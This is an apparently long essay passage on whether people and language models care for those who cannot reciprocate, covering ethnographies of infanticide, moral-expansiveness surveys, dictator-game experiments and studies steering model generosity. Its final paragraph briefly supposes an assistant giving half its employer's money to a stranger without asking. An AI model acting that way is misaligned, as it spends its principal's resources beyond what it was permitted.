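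The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Ik of Uganda during a famine in the 1960s and wrote that they had lost nearly all concern for one another, leaving the old to starve and turning small children out to feed themselves. When Cathryn Townsend and colleagues worked with the Ik decades later, they found people who shared food readily and thought it right to do so. Turnbull had probably mistaken the effects of starvation for a permanent feature of Ik culture. He may also have exaggerated, as several later visitors thought.

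Hunger doesn't explain why the Ache killed so many more children than the !Kung. The Ache lived in a forest with plenty of game and ate well by the standards of foragers, while the !Kung lived in a semi-desert and were noticeably thinner. Some of the Ache killings had little to do with food. When an adult died, the others sometimes killed a child to accompany the dead person in the grave. Adultery made infanticide acceptable in 15 of Daly and Wilson's societies. It does not make a baby harder to feed, though it may make a husband less willing to feed it.

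Both peoples shared meat widely and relied on companions they could trust, so a difference in cooperation is unlikely to explain the gap. It looks more like a difference in custom. The pension models allow for such a difference, because they can sustain care for the dependent C as easily as neglect of him. This comparison involves only two peoples, and they differ in many other ways.

Rich societies have neglected helpless children too. London's Foundling Hospital opened in 1741 to take in babies whose parents could not keep them. In 1756 Parliament gave it money on the condition that it accept every infant brought to its doors. Nearly 15,000 arrived in less than four years, some after long journeys in baskets, and about two thirds of them died. Parliament then ended the grant. Britain was among the wealthiest countries in the world and was paying for a war on several continents. It could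 have afforded to save many more of these children, but although enough people cared to set up the hospital, they did not care enough to pay for all the nurses it needed.

### Mourning, late naming and justifying stories

The hospital's records also include evidence of what the parents felt. Many mothers left a token with the baby, such as a piece of ribbon or half of a coin, so that they could identify the child if they were able to return. The hospital admitted more than 16,000 infants by 1760, and parents reclaimed 152 of them. Most of the mothers who left a token must have known that they would probably not return. Hospital staff asked for identifying marks, so a token was not always the mother's own idea.

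It is harder to judge feelings in societies without such records, but the timing of infanticide is one clue. Brewis reports that where people accept infanticide, they nearly always do it within a day or two of birth, and hardly ever after the age of two. Waiting to see how the child developed would tell them much more about its chances, so killing at birth suggests that they expected to become attached. A purely practical explanation is that each day of nursing uses up food and delays the next pregnancy.

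Many peoples also wait before naming a child. Quillette quotes the anthropologist Bruce Knauft on the Gebusi of New Guinea, who don't name infants or think of them as fully human until their first teeth appear, at about seven months. In the group he described, 38 per cent of infants died in their first year, and Knauft thought it was almost as if the community were protecting itself from becoming too close to children who were likely to die. The Snanaimuq of the Pacific Northwest waited years to name a child.

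This interpretation is appealing, but researchers have hardly tested it. If it is correct, peoples who lose more infants should wait longer before naming them. Late naming could also make parents care less, the opposite of what Knauft suggests, and so raise the death rate. A similar delay may exist even where few infants die. In a 2018 study by Prarthana Franklin, Anthony Volk and Irene Wong, Canadian adults rated babies as cuter at six months than at birth.

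People who kill infants or the old often describe the killing as something other than murder. In Japan, parents who killed a newborn could say that they had returned it to the other world, from which it might be reborn at a better time. Shalinsky and Glascock (1988), in *Killing infants and the aged in nonindustrial societies*, found similar ideas in ethnographies from many places. People regarded newborns and the decrepit old as in transition between the living and the dead, and so as not complete persons. This let people kill them without thinking that they had broken the rule against killing.

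Similar beliefs put disabled children at risk today. In *From the day they are born*, interviewees in four West African countries said others regarded a child's impairment as a curse, a punishment from God or the result of witchcraft. A mother in Sierra Leone said people would call a blind child "the devil", and one in Niger said some women would rather their disabled child died.

These stories can be read as evidence of concern. People who felt nothing for a baby would not need a reason to kill it, so those who say it is really a spirit may be answering an objection they feel themselves. But they may also simply believe the stories. Someone who sincerely thinks a child is a demon is no more suppressing his pity than a man who shoots a wolf near his sheep.

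One way to tell whether the belief that newborns are incomplete persons motivates infanticide or only permits it is to see whether people act on it when they could raise the child without hardship. Shalinsky and Glascock describe the killings as occasional responses to short-term changes in economic and environmental conditions. If people always hold the belief but kill newborns only in bad years, the belief permits the killing but doesn't motivate it. Those parents probably did care about their newborns, but hunger outweighed their concern. Where people kill every child with a certain defect, however well they are eating, the belief itself seems to motivate the killing.

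Researchers who worked in north-east Brazil in the twentieth century disagreed about what poor mothers felt when their babies died. Nancy Scheper-Hughes studied a shantytown where a great many infants died. She reported that mothers judged some babies to lack the will to live, gave them less food and care, and did not weep when they died. She thought poverty had taught these women to hold back their love until a child seemed likely to survive. Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun, who worked in the same region, objected that the women believed a mother's tears would wet the wings of her dead child and keep it from flying to heaven. They described mothers who had taken their sick babies to healers, then walked long distances to clinics and queued for hours, often to be turned away.

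## Surveys of moral rules and of who counts

Daly and Wilson searched an archive of ethnographies for the circumstances in which people accepted infanticide. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched the same archive for behaviour that people praise. They were testing morality-as-cooperation, the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation. If the theory is right, people everywhere should approve of behaviour that solves these problems. The researchers did not set out to study whether people also approve of caring for beings who cannot reciprocate.

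### Seven rules in 60 societies

Curry and colleagues derived seven rules from game theory and evolutionary biology. They included bravery and deference, which may look out of place, because rivals who display their strength and give way to whoever is stronger can settle a dispute without injuring each other.

They used a sample of 60 societies representing every region of the world, and gathered 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Curry and Mullins read each paragraph and noted whether it described people treating any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the relevant paragraphs separately, and the three then resolved their disagreements through discussion. Of the resulting 962 moral judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired those who stole openly because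 it showed they weren't intimidated.

| Rule | Societies where the researchers found approval, out of 60 | Beings who cannot reciprocate whom the rule might protect |
|---|---|---|
| Help your family | 47 | The family's own infants and frail relatives |
| Help your group | 44 | Members' dependents, if they count as members |
| Return favours and injuries | 43 | None |
| Be brave | 32 | People in danger, when rescuing them takes courage |
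| Defer to superiors | 35 | The old, where they rank as superiors |
| Divide disputed goods fairly | 9 | None |
| Respect others' property | 54 | Anyone whom others accept as an owner |

These counts are probably too low. The readers found more of the rules in societies with more material in the archive, so a missing rule may only mean that no ethnographer wrote it down.

Care for infants comes under helping family. The instructions to the readers gave "being a loving mother" and "caring for a frail relative" as examples, so approval of such care seems to be about as widespread as approval of returning favours. But the theory counts it as cooperation only because relatives share genes, as in Hamilton's rule, not because the infant gives anything back. A mind without relatives could solve every other problem on the list and have no use for the rule to help family. That rule also leaves open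 which newborns a family must raise, so people can praise loving mothers and still accept the killing of a twin.

### What the readers were not looking for

None of the seven rules covers animals, people who don't yet exist or a stranger's dependents, but the paragraphs may well have contained relevant evidence. Curry and colleagues found ample praise for sharing and generosity, but left it out because they often could not tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or anyone at all. The third reader had counted such cases as fairness, which is why the readers' initial agreement on that rule was poor. If some of those people were sharing with someone who could never repay them, the results would not show it.

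The omission follows from the theory. Moral foundations theory, a rival account, lists care as a basic part of morality. Curry and colleagues object that "care" lumps together kinds of help with different origins. The objection is reasonable, since people may feed a daughter and a guest for different reasons. However, readers who look for seven kinds of cooperation can find only those seven. Their nearly unanimous result is good evidence that people seldom condemn cooperation, but it does not show whether people also approve of helping those with whom they cannot cooperate.

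The psychologist Paul Bloom made a similar objection in a comment published with the paper. He argued that to show that morality is cooperation, researchers must also show that people don't moralise other things. He doubted that any culture is indifferent to what happens to the corpse of a loved one. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban pointed to the protection of cows in India, which they said continued even when people were starving.

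Curry and colleagues replied that corpses can spread disease, so disposing of them properly protects other people. They suggested that Hindus might protect cows as members of the family, as symbols of the group, out of gratitude, or as signs of wealth. Any of these could be correct, but with so many explanations available, it is hard to imagine a protected animal that the theory could not accommodate.

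They also deny that harm is wrong in itself. On their account, people condemn an unprovoked attack because it is uncooperative, approve of punishment because it supports cooperation, and regard harm in competition as neutral. It is unclear what this implies for C, the man who can produce nothing, if he has no relatives and nobody is competing with him.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) later extended the test to 256 societies in *Moral universals*, using software to search ethnographies for words connected with the seven rules. They again found most of the rules in most societies, in every region, and their results matched the earlier hand-coding well. This makes it less likely that the original 60 societies were unusual. But the software searched only for the same seven rules, so it could not have found any others.

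A questionnaire that wasn't based on cooperation theory produced a different list. Curry and colleagues summarise a study in which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz had students and teachers in 20 countries rate the importance of 56 values. He concluded that his category of "universalism", which includes concern for the welfare of all people and for nature, was nearly universal. People gave it more weight in societies organised around contracts than in communal ones. Students and teachers are a narrow sample, but the study suggests that many people will express broad concern when asked.

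### How far people say their concern extends

In 2016 Charlie Crimston and colleagues introduced the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which measures how widely people extend moral concern. Participants place 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, villains, animals and plants, on a diagram of concentric circles. An entity scores 3 in the inner circle, 2 in the outer circle, 1 at the fringes and 0 outside, so totals run from 0 to 90.

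Chinese and American participants have produced similar rankings of who counts. According to *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, Chinese participants put family and close friends at the centre, followed by fellow citizens and respected people such as charity workers. They put foreigners and people with a mental illness at the fringes, and evildoers outside. This order fits closeness and good conduct better than it fits people's power to help or harm, since evildoers can do a great deal of harm. A contractarian could still say that evildoers lose their place by breaking the rules.

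For *Moral expansiveness around the world* (2023), Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues gave the scale to 6,665 people, mostly students, through 41 universities. The average total was 45.9, or about 1.5 per entity, which is between the fringes and the outer circle. Differences between countries accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. People who trusted others more tended to have wider moral circles, and people who saw a larger gap between rich and poor in their country tended to have narrower ones. These are correlations, and people with wide circles may be more trusting as a result.

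The total score on the scale is a poor measure of concern for beings who cannot reciprocate. A student who put 15 humans in the inner circle and left everything else outside, including every animal, would score 45. So would a student who excluded nothing, with 15 entities in the outer circle and 15 at the fringes. The scale also has no category for infants or future people.

Larger surveys have compared concern for people with concern for nature. The psychologist Kyle Fiore Law has led much of the recent work. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, combined student samples with national surveys of 640,178 people. At least a quarter of participants valued nature more than humans, and about 35 per cent put humans first. Valuing nature more was more common in countries with higher human development, though national characteristics explained only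 5 to 7 per cent of the variation. Some of these people may value nature because human life depends on it, so their answers don't necessarily show concern for animals for their own sake.

### Future people

Most people seem to give future people some moral standing, but less than they give people alive today. *Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) found this bias towards the present in five studies with 1,652 participants.

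People may care less about future generations because they generally prefer benefits sooner, or because they care less about strangers than about friends. Law, Amormino and colleagues, in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, tested both explanations with 5,801 students in 12 countries. How much participants discounted the interests of socially distant people predicted their judgements about future generations better than their impatience did. So concern for posterity seems to be related to concern for living strangers, most of whom will also never return it.

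Americans also care substantially about future generations but underestimate how much other Americans do, according to the researchers' account in The Conversation (2026) of two surveys of 1,000 American adults in total. One group gave its own views, and the other guessed what the average American thought. One question listed the present generation and the next 50, at 25 years each, and asked how many belonged inside the "moral circle". A norm like the ones in the pension models needs people to expect that others will enforce it, so a concern that most people share may have little effect if each of them thinks it is unusual.

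The answers are also easy to change. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) ran three studies with 8,775 people, including a replication in five countries. Some participants imagined leading a committee that protects future generations, and others worked through a philosophical exercise about reducing harm to later people. Both exercises raised the concern that participants expressed. These people may never have thought about the matter, but an answer that a short exercise can change may be a poor guide to what the person would do a month later.

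### Professed concern and payment

Surveys can show which beings people say they care about and how many people say so, but not what people would give up for them. A respondent can place a cow in the outer circle of moral concern without giving up beef.

There is some evidence that people's survey answers are related to how they behave. *Group Identity, Moral Expansiveness, and Generosity Across 69 Countries* covers 51,404 adults who divided a sum of money between themselves and charities at home and abroad. Those with wider moral circles kept less for themselves and gave more to both kinds of charity. People who felt they belonged socially also tended to have wider circles, so caring about strangers doesn't seem to require weak ties at home.

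In October 2025, *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* compared ordinary participants with two groups of people who had helped strangers: "extraordinary altruists", who had gone to unusual lengths to do so, and "effective altruists", who try to help where it does the most good. Both groups expressed more concern than ordinary participants for foreigners, stigmatised people, villains and the more sentient animals. The extraordinary altruists reported caring as much as ordinary participants about family and friends, while the effective altruists reported caring somewhat less. We can't tell whether wider concern led these people to help strangers or resulted from it.

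Whether concern leads to action also depends on how people make decisions together. In a 2014 experiment by Oliver Hauser and colleagues, groups drew on a resource that later groups would need. Groups usually used too much when individuals chose freely, but the resource lasted when the group took a binding vote, because the generous majority could restrain the selfish minority. A survey of the participants could have found the same views in both versions.

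### Whether broad concern depends on safety

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that broad moral concern depends heavily on circumstances, though the small role of national differences in these surveys might suggest a stable human tendency. They start from what they call an anomaly. If morality evolved to help groups cooperate and compete, moral concern should be limited to those who can contribute or make trouble, yet many countries punish cruelty to animals and pay for the care of severely disabled people. They point out that an early human group that refused to exploit animals would have given up meat, skins and labour to its rivals.

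The philosopher Philip Kitcher has suggested that extending moral concern to more people is now advantageous, because poor and oppressed people increasingly have the technology to retaliate. He also thinks domesticated animals have in a sense joined human society. Buchanan and Powell reply that animals cannot retaliate, and that the harm from neglecting the world's poor falls mostly on the poor.

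Buchanan and Powell explain how broad concern is possible by comparing people to water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop, since armour slows them down and uses energy. Hostility to outsiders also has drawbacks, because it prevents trade, marriage and alliances. Buchanan and Powell think it develops mainly where people grow up with signs of threat, such as infectious disease, violent neighbours or competition for food. They call inclusive morality a "luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions, and add that safety makes it possible but doesn't guarantee it.

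Buchanan and Powell cite experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues in which one player proposes how to split some money and a stranger can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People from societies with developed markets made fairer offers. This supports the view that treatment of strangers varies with circumstances, but the stranger, unlike C, could punish a mean offer. The account of threat has the same limitation. Safety may explain why people stop fearing foreigners, but a disabled newborn or a hen was never a rival. Buchanan and Powell therefore need something else, such as parental feeling or the kind of reasoning Singer described, to explain why people who are safe would care about such beings.

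Others could argue that humans are naturally inclusive. Buchanan and Powell discuss the possibility that the earliest humans lived in small, isolated families. Almost everyone they met would have been a relative, so a disposition to help anyone would have served them well, and larger groups would later have taught their members to restrict it. But Buchanan and Powell think the evidence favours the view that early humans already lived in competing groups. Singer's theory gives a different reason to expect inclusive concern to be stable, since a good argument for counting a foreigner's pain remains good when conditions worsen.

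If Buchanan and Powell are right, people's moral circles will shrink when life becomes dangerous, or when enough people wrongly believe that it has. If broad concern is instead stable, hardship should reduce how much people can do for others but barely change their views about who counts, and their care for others should recover soon after the hardship ends. To test this properly, researchers would need to question the same people before and after a war or famine. The Moral Expansiveness Scale dates only from 2016, so they have no such record for earlier disasters.

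Comparisons between countries give mixed results. *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 144 countries, the poorer and more unequal ones scored lower on measures of concern for future generations and farsighted policy. But poor governments have less money for long-term policies, whatever their citizens think. In a survey of 123,502 people in 34 countries, those who saw themselves as better off felt more obliged to make sacrifices for future lives. Kirkland and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of moral circles and national income, prosperity, democracy or the murder rate. Their test is weak, because university students tend to be fairly secure and rich countries were overrepresented.

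Law and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave some of 1,264 Americans more to share out than others. Those with more gave more to future generations, but not proportionately more. Economists call something a luxury when people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer, so these gifts were not luxuries in that sense. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought "luxury good" a strange term for what Buchanan and Powell meant. Buchanan and Powell's claim, however, is about growing up in safety, which a larger allowance in an experiment does not provide.

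The best support for Buchanan and Powell's prediction is the deliberate spread of fear. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats and bacilli. They report that a manual told schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. They also observe that propagandists need to call people vermin only if most of the audience already thinks human beings deserve consideration.

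The Nazi government also killed disabled people, who were not a hostile group to fear. Propaganda presented them as an expense. Officials had about 70,000 patients gassed in 1940 and 1941 and gave their families false causes of death, presumably because they expected many Germans to object. In August 1941 the bishop of Münster condemned the killings from the pulpit. The government halted the gassing of patients that month, but doctors went on killing them with drugs and starvation.

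## Dictator games with people and with language models

The dictator game is the simplest experiment economists use to try to measure concern for strangers with money instead of survey questions. One player, the dictator, receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say and cannot respond. The two usually never meet or learn each other's names.

In the ultimatum game, which Joseph Henrich and colleagues used, a selfish person might offer $4 for fear that the other player will reject anything less. In the dictator game, the other player can't punish or reward the dictator, so a dictator who gives $4 seems to care about someone who can't reciprocate. Researchers have also had language models play the dictator.

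But the second player is powerless only within the game. He is usually another student, no poorer than the dictator, and in ordinary life he can return favours and hold grudges. A dictator might share with him out of a habit she formed among people who reciprocate, yet do nothing for C, the man who can never produce anything.

### What people give and why they might give it

In 2011 Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred papers on the dictator game. Dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money on average. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing, so those who gave anything gave about 44 per cent on average. About 17 per cent gave exactly half and 5 per cent gave everything. Dictators gave more to recipients who seemed to deserve help, and less when they had earned the money or the sum was large.

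The size of a dictator's gift isn't enough to tell us why she gave it. If she gives $2.50 out of $10, she may care how the other player fares, or she may be following a norm that people should share a windfall. She may also want to think of herself as generous, or want others to think so, as in the experiments on observed helping.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, use a simple formula for norm-following. Applied to this game, a dictator who gives *g* dollars when the norm is to give *n* values the outcome at

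10 − *g* − γ(*n* − *g*)²

where γ measures how much she minds falling short of the norm. If *n* is 5 and γ is 0.2, she does best by giving $2.50. If γ is 0.1 or less, she gives nothing.

Now take a dictator who ignores norms but cares about the other player's welfare a little over half as much as her own. If each player's welfare is the square root of the money he or she ends up with, she chooses *g* to maximise

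√(10 − *g*) + 0.58√*g*

and she also gives about $2.50. To tell the two dictators apart, researchers have to change the game. A dictator who acts from concern should respond only to how much money each player ends up with. One who follows norms should respond to anything that changes what seems expected of her, and one who protects her image should respond to anything that changes what her choice reveals.

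Some evidence suggests that people expect sharing. Brañas-Garza (2009), in *Expected Behavior in the Dictator Game*, ran the game in Baja California and paid players for correctly guessing what dictators would do. Recipients most often guessed an equal split, and only 10 per cent guessed that they would get nothing. Dictators expected less sharing, with 45 per cent guessing nothing and 40 per cent an equal split. But their guesses were unrelated to what they gave, which is odd if they were simply doing what they thought was usual.

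### Taking, leaving and looking away

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) let dictators take money as well as give it. His players were University of Maryland students. Both players started with $5, and the dictator had another $5 to divide. In the last version, everyone first earned the money by spending half an hour sorting mail for a charity.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer to the other player |
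|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, all of it earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

When List added the option of taking $1 to the basic dictator game, the share of dictators who gave money fell by half from about 71 per cent. The share should have stayed about the same if dictators cared only about how much each player ends up with. A dictator who gives $1 in the basic game because she cares a little about the other player can still give $1 in the new game, with the same result for both players, so she should still give it. Only people who gave nothing in the basic game should have any use for the new option.

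List suggests that people infer which norm applies from the options available. If a dictator can only give, giving nothing is the meanest thing she can do. If she can also take, giving nothing becomes a moderate choice that doesn't make her seem entirely selfish. This fits both norm-following and concern for self-image.

List's dictators were still less selfish than they could have been. About half of those who could take $5 took $4.50 or more, but the average player took only half of the other player's money. When everyone had earned the money, two thirds neither gave nor took. They seem to have respected a stranger's earnings without feeling that they owed him any of their own. C would gain little from this kind of restraint, since he has no earnings.

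Nicholas Bardsley ran a similar experiment with similar results. Engel had found that the option to take made no statistically significant difference across studies. But according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an archive of replications, Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and found that the option did make a substantial difference, although the rest of the analysis held up.

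Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let dictators in a $10 game leave with $9 instead of playing. If they left, the other player got nothing and never learned about the game. About a third of the dictators left. Neither selfishness nor concern for the other player easily explains this, since a dictator who stayed could have kept all $10, or kept $9 and given away $1. Leaving would make sense for a dictator who wanted the money but didn't want the other player to know she had kept it from him. In another version, where the other player would never find out where any gift came from, almost nobody left.

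Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006), in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, found that 74 per cent of people shared when they had to play a dictator game, but less than a third did when they could opt out. Outside the laboratory, people can often avoid those who need help. Someone who gives to beggars she meets but crosses the road to avoid them when she can would look generous in most dictator games, because she could not opt out.

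People also avoid information about how their choices affect others. In a 2007 experiment, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang hid from dictators whether the option that paid them more would leave the other player worse off. The dictators could find out for free by clicking a button. Nearly half didn't click, and far fewer dictators chose the fair division than in a version that showed all the payments. A person who cared about the other player would have wanted to know, but one who mainly wanted to avoid thinking of herself as unfair had a good reason not to click.

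### Hiding the dictator, and changing the recipient

In the ordinary game, the experimenter can usually see what each dictator gave. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues prevented this in 1994 with a double-blind design. Each dictator privately opened an envelope containing ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, took out any ten pieces, and sealed up the rest. A few envelopes held only blank slips, so a sealed envelope with no money in it didn't prove that a dictator had kept it all. About two thirds of the dictators gave nothing, compared with about a fifth in the ordinary version.

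Some dictators give even when nobody can identify them. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, compared a double-blind game with one in which the recipients didn't know they were part of an experiment, and giving was much the same in both. These dictators therefore seem to have some inner motive, although it could as easily be a rule they hold themselves to as concern for the recipient.

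Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman kept the double-blind design but replaced the anonymous student recipient with the American Red Cross, and the average gift rose from about 10 per cent of the money to about 30 per cent. This is the best evidence for concern in the dictator literature, because anonymity was the same in both versions and the main difference was how much good the money could do. It also suggests that the standard game gives dictators little reason for concern. A dictator who ignores a healthy student who already has $5 might still help someone who is hungry. But giving to a charity is also a more satisfying way to feel generous than giving to a classmate, so self-image could explain part of the increase.

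### Players who don't know they are playing

Everyone in these experiments knew that researchers were studying them. Robert Kurzban's *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes a version that Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran in Las Vegas with people who didn't know. One man stood near a bus stop, talking on the phone. A second man approached someone who was waiting alone, said he was late for his ride to the airport, and offered the person his last $20 in casino chips. He told some people that they could split the chips with the man on the phone. Nobody gave the man on the phone anything. A comparison group who knew they were in a study divided the chips between envelopes marked "keep" and "give", and gave about as much as laboratory players usually do.

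Guido Biele objected in a comment on Decision Science News that a laboratory dictator knows the other player also came for the experiment, while the man at the bus stop was a stranger who happened to be there. A commenter on *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, a LessWrong discussion, suggested having both people ask for the chips, so that each had the same claim to them, but noted that the two would then be face to face, and the one who got nothing might recognise the other later.

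Biele's objection is fair, and it supports the view that people who give in the laboratory are mostly following norms. The Las Vegas version removed the suggestion that the money was for sharing. It is weaker evidence about concern for the helpless, because a man with a phone gave no sign that he needed $10.

People sometimes share even when they don't know they are in an experiment. *From the Lab to the Field* (Stoop, 2012) reports another version of the game, run using envelopes, in which unsuspecting players were quite generous. Whether people share a windfall evidently depends a good deal on how it reaches them and who else seems to have a claim to it.

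### Language models as dictators

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave the game to eight language models, which newer models have since replaced. The eight included small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and open models such as Meta's Llama 3. The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and gave each version to every model ten times. They also varied the sum, the unit, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a user's message).

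Most of the models usually split the money equally, giving much more than the 28 per cent that people give. When they didn't split it equally, they tended to give more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, while Alibaba's Qwen was selfish more often than the others.

Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to how much the models gave, but the long prompt that DeepSeek wrote for its own chatbot made several companies' models more generous. Gemini gave more when the sum was larger, whereas people give less. It was also far more generous when the researchers wrote "BTC" than when they wrote "Bitcoin". The DeepSeek and Claude models stayed close to an equal split under every condition.

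List's experiment shows that people are sensitive to presentation too, but adding the option to take changes what a dictator can do, while writing "BTC" for "Bitcoin" does not. If a model's gift depends on the abbreviation, the amount it gives is partly a result of arbitrary phrasing, and a test that uses only one wording could make the same model look kind or mean.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared twelve open models with people in several economic games. For the dictator game, he used Engel's 28 per cent as the human standard. None of the models met the criterion he had set in advance, which required the 90 per cent confidence interval for a model's average to lie within 5 percentage points of that figure. In the ultimatum game, where people offer about 40 per cent, the models' average offers ranged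 from 20 to 60 per cent, and only one model matched the human figure.

Bin Tareaf also separated changes that gave a model new information from changes that only rearranged what it had. He ran too few altered versions of the one-shot games to test them statistically. In the repeated games, new information shifted behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons, and rearrangement did so in 8 of 71. Most of the instability was therefore a response to new information, such as an instruction to be self-interested. But rearrangement sometimes had a large effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat, reversing the order in which the instructions listed the two actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

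All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf says his results don't establish how the strongest models behave. The one model in his group trained in step-by-step reasoning responded to the payoffs much more accurately than the others, so the stronger reasoning models of 2026 may well play differently, though it is hard to guess in which direction. Reasoning carefully about the instructions could lead a model to treat the game as a puzzle about maximising its payoff and keep everything, or as a test of character and share.

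Training a model on documents about people also affects how it treats them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on matched sets of about 12,000 invented documents. The sets described the same uses of AI and differed only in the motives they attributed to the users. Some copies were trained on documents that described most users as wanting to help others, and some on documents that described most users as wanting to exploit them.

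Kumar and colleagues then ran a dictator game in which they tripled whatever the model gave. The copies that had read about kind users gave more on average to an AI user than the copies that had read about exploitative users, though the second group's giving varied a good deal between training runs.

The effect was clearer in the trust game, where the recipient can send some of the tripled money back. Kumar and colleagues showed the models a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned very little. The copies that had read about exploiters sent this person 8 cents out of $10. They sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, although the person still received the rest. Apparently, they had sent so little mainly to avoid being cheated, rather than to keep the person from getting the money.

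### Changing what a model gives from the inside

Researchers can partly inspect what leads a language model to give in a dictator game, which they can't do with a person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. With neutral instructions, it gave away 46.4 per cent of 100 units on average. The average rose to 49.1 per cent when the instructions called it "a generous decision maker" and fell to 22.1 per cent when they called it "a selfish decision maker", which is still only a little less than the average person gives.

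The two sets of instructions differed by one word, so Zhang and colleagues could look for what that word changed inside the model. At each of its 32 layers, the model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, *h*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction, *d*, and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as an equal share.

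For each layer they computed the difference between the two conditions,

δ = *h*(generous) − *h*(selfish)

and scored every feature by how closely its direction lined up with that difference, using the product δ · *d*. They kept features that showed up consistently when they changed the sum or replaced "generous" and "selfish" with words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". From these they took the 2,048 with the highest scores, about one in every 4,000 of the features in the model.

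A feature can accompany generous choices without causing them. To test for causation, Zhang and colleagues ran the model with the generous instructions but replaced the values of selected features with those from the selfish run. Changing 328 features that are more active in multi-step reasoning than in quick judgements reduced the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Changing 328 randomly chosen unclassified features reduced it by 0.6 points.

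They then added up the changes in the features they had classified to form a single direction, *f*, and pushed the model along it under neutral instructions:

*h*′ = *h* + α*f*

Positive values of α moved the gift towards an equal split, and negative values moved it towards nothing. The same push changed behaviour in other games. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4 per cent of its money without the push, 43.2 per cent with a positive push and 2.8 per cent with a negative one. The push barely affected the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it didn't simply make every number larger.

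This is good evidence that the model has a general internal representation of how to divide things between itself and others, and that the representation affects what it does. It's less clear that the representation has much to do with concern. In the ultimatum game, the positive push raised the lowest offer the model would accept, as we would expect from a responder who cared more about equal division. A responder who cared more about the other player would accept less.

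The other features suggest the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues sorted some of them by the words they made the model more likely to produce. Changing features linked to strategy, with words such as "split", "equal" and "zero", altered the gifts substantially, but changing those linked to emotion, with words such as "sad" and "exciting", had little effect. This doesn't rule out concern, since a person's sympathy might not show up as words about emotion either. And because the researchers found all these features by comparing "generous" with "selfish", the features may mainly reflect how the model plays an assigned role.

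### What a model's gift can mean

A language model playing the dictator has no real money to give, even if its instructions say it does. With small sums, using imaginary money makes less difference than one might expect, at least when people play. In *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024) had 1,195 people split £1 with someone else. Some were actually paid, some had a one in ten chance of being paid, and some knew the money was imaginary. The average gift did not differ significantly between the groups, although choices varied less when the money was imaginary.

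People dividing an imaginary pound can answer as they would with a real one, because they know what it would buy, but a model has no use for money. In the formula for concern, the dictator keeps some of the money only because she values her own welfare too. A model with no use for money would therefore give everything if it cared about the recipient even slightly, and would have no reason to prefer one amount to another if it didn't care at all. An equal split fits neither case, and looks more like the result of applying a rule about fair division.

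The behavior of the models that often gave away most of the money was somewhat more consistent with concern. But one of them was Gemini, and how much it gave depended on how the researchers abbreviated Bitcoin.

When an AI system divides money, the money usually belongs to the person it works for. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate how socially appropriate eleven ways of dividing £10 were. In some cases a person made the division, and in others the person had left it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm and not just their private opinion. They rated divisions as less appropriate when a model made them, though the most common ratings stayed the same.

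An assistant that gives half of its employer's money to a stranger without asking is being generous with money that isn't its own. A user might reasonably call this a fault, whatever the same split would show about a person playing the dictator game.

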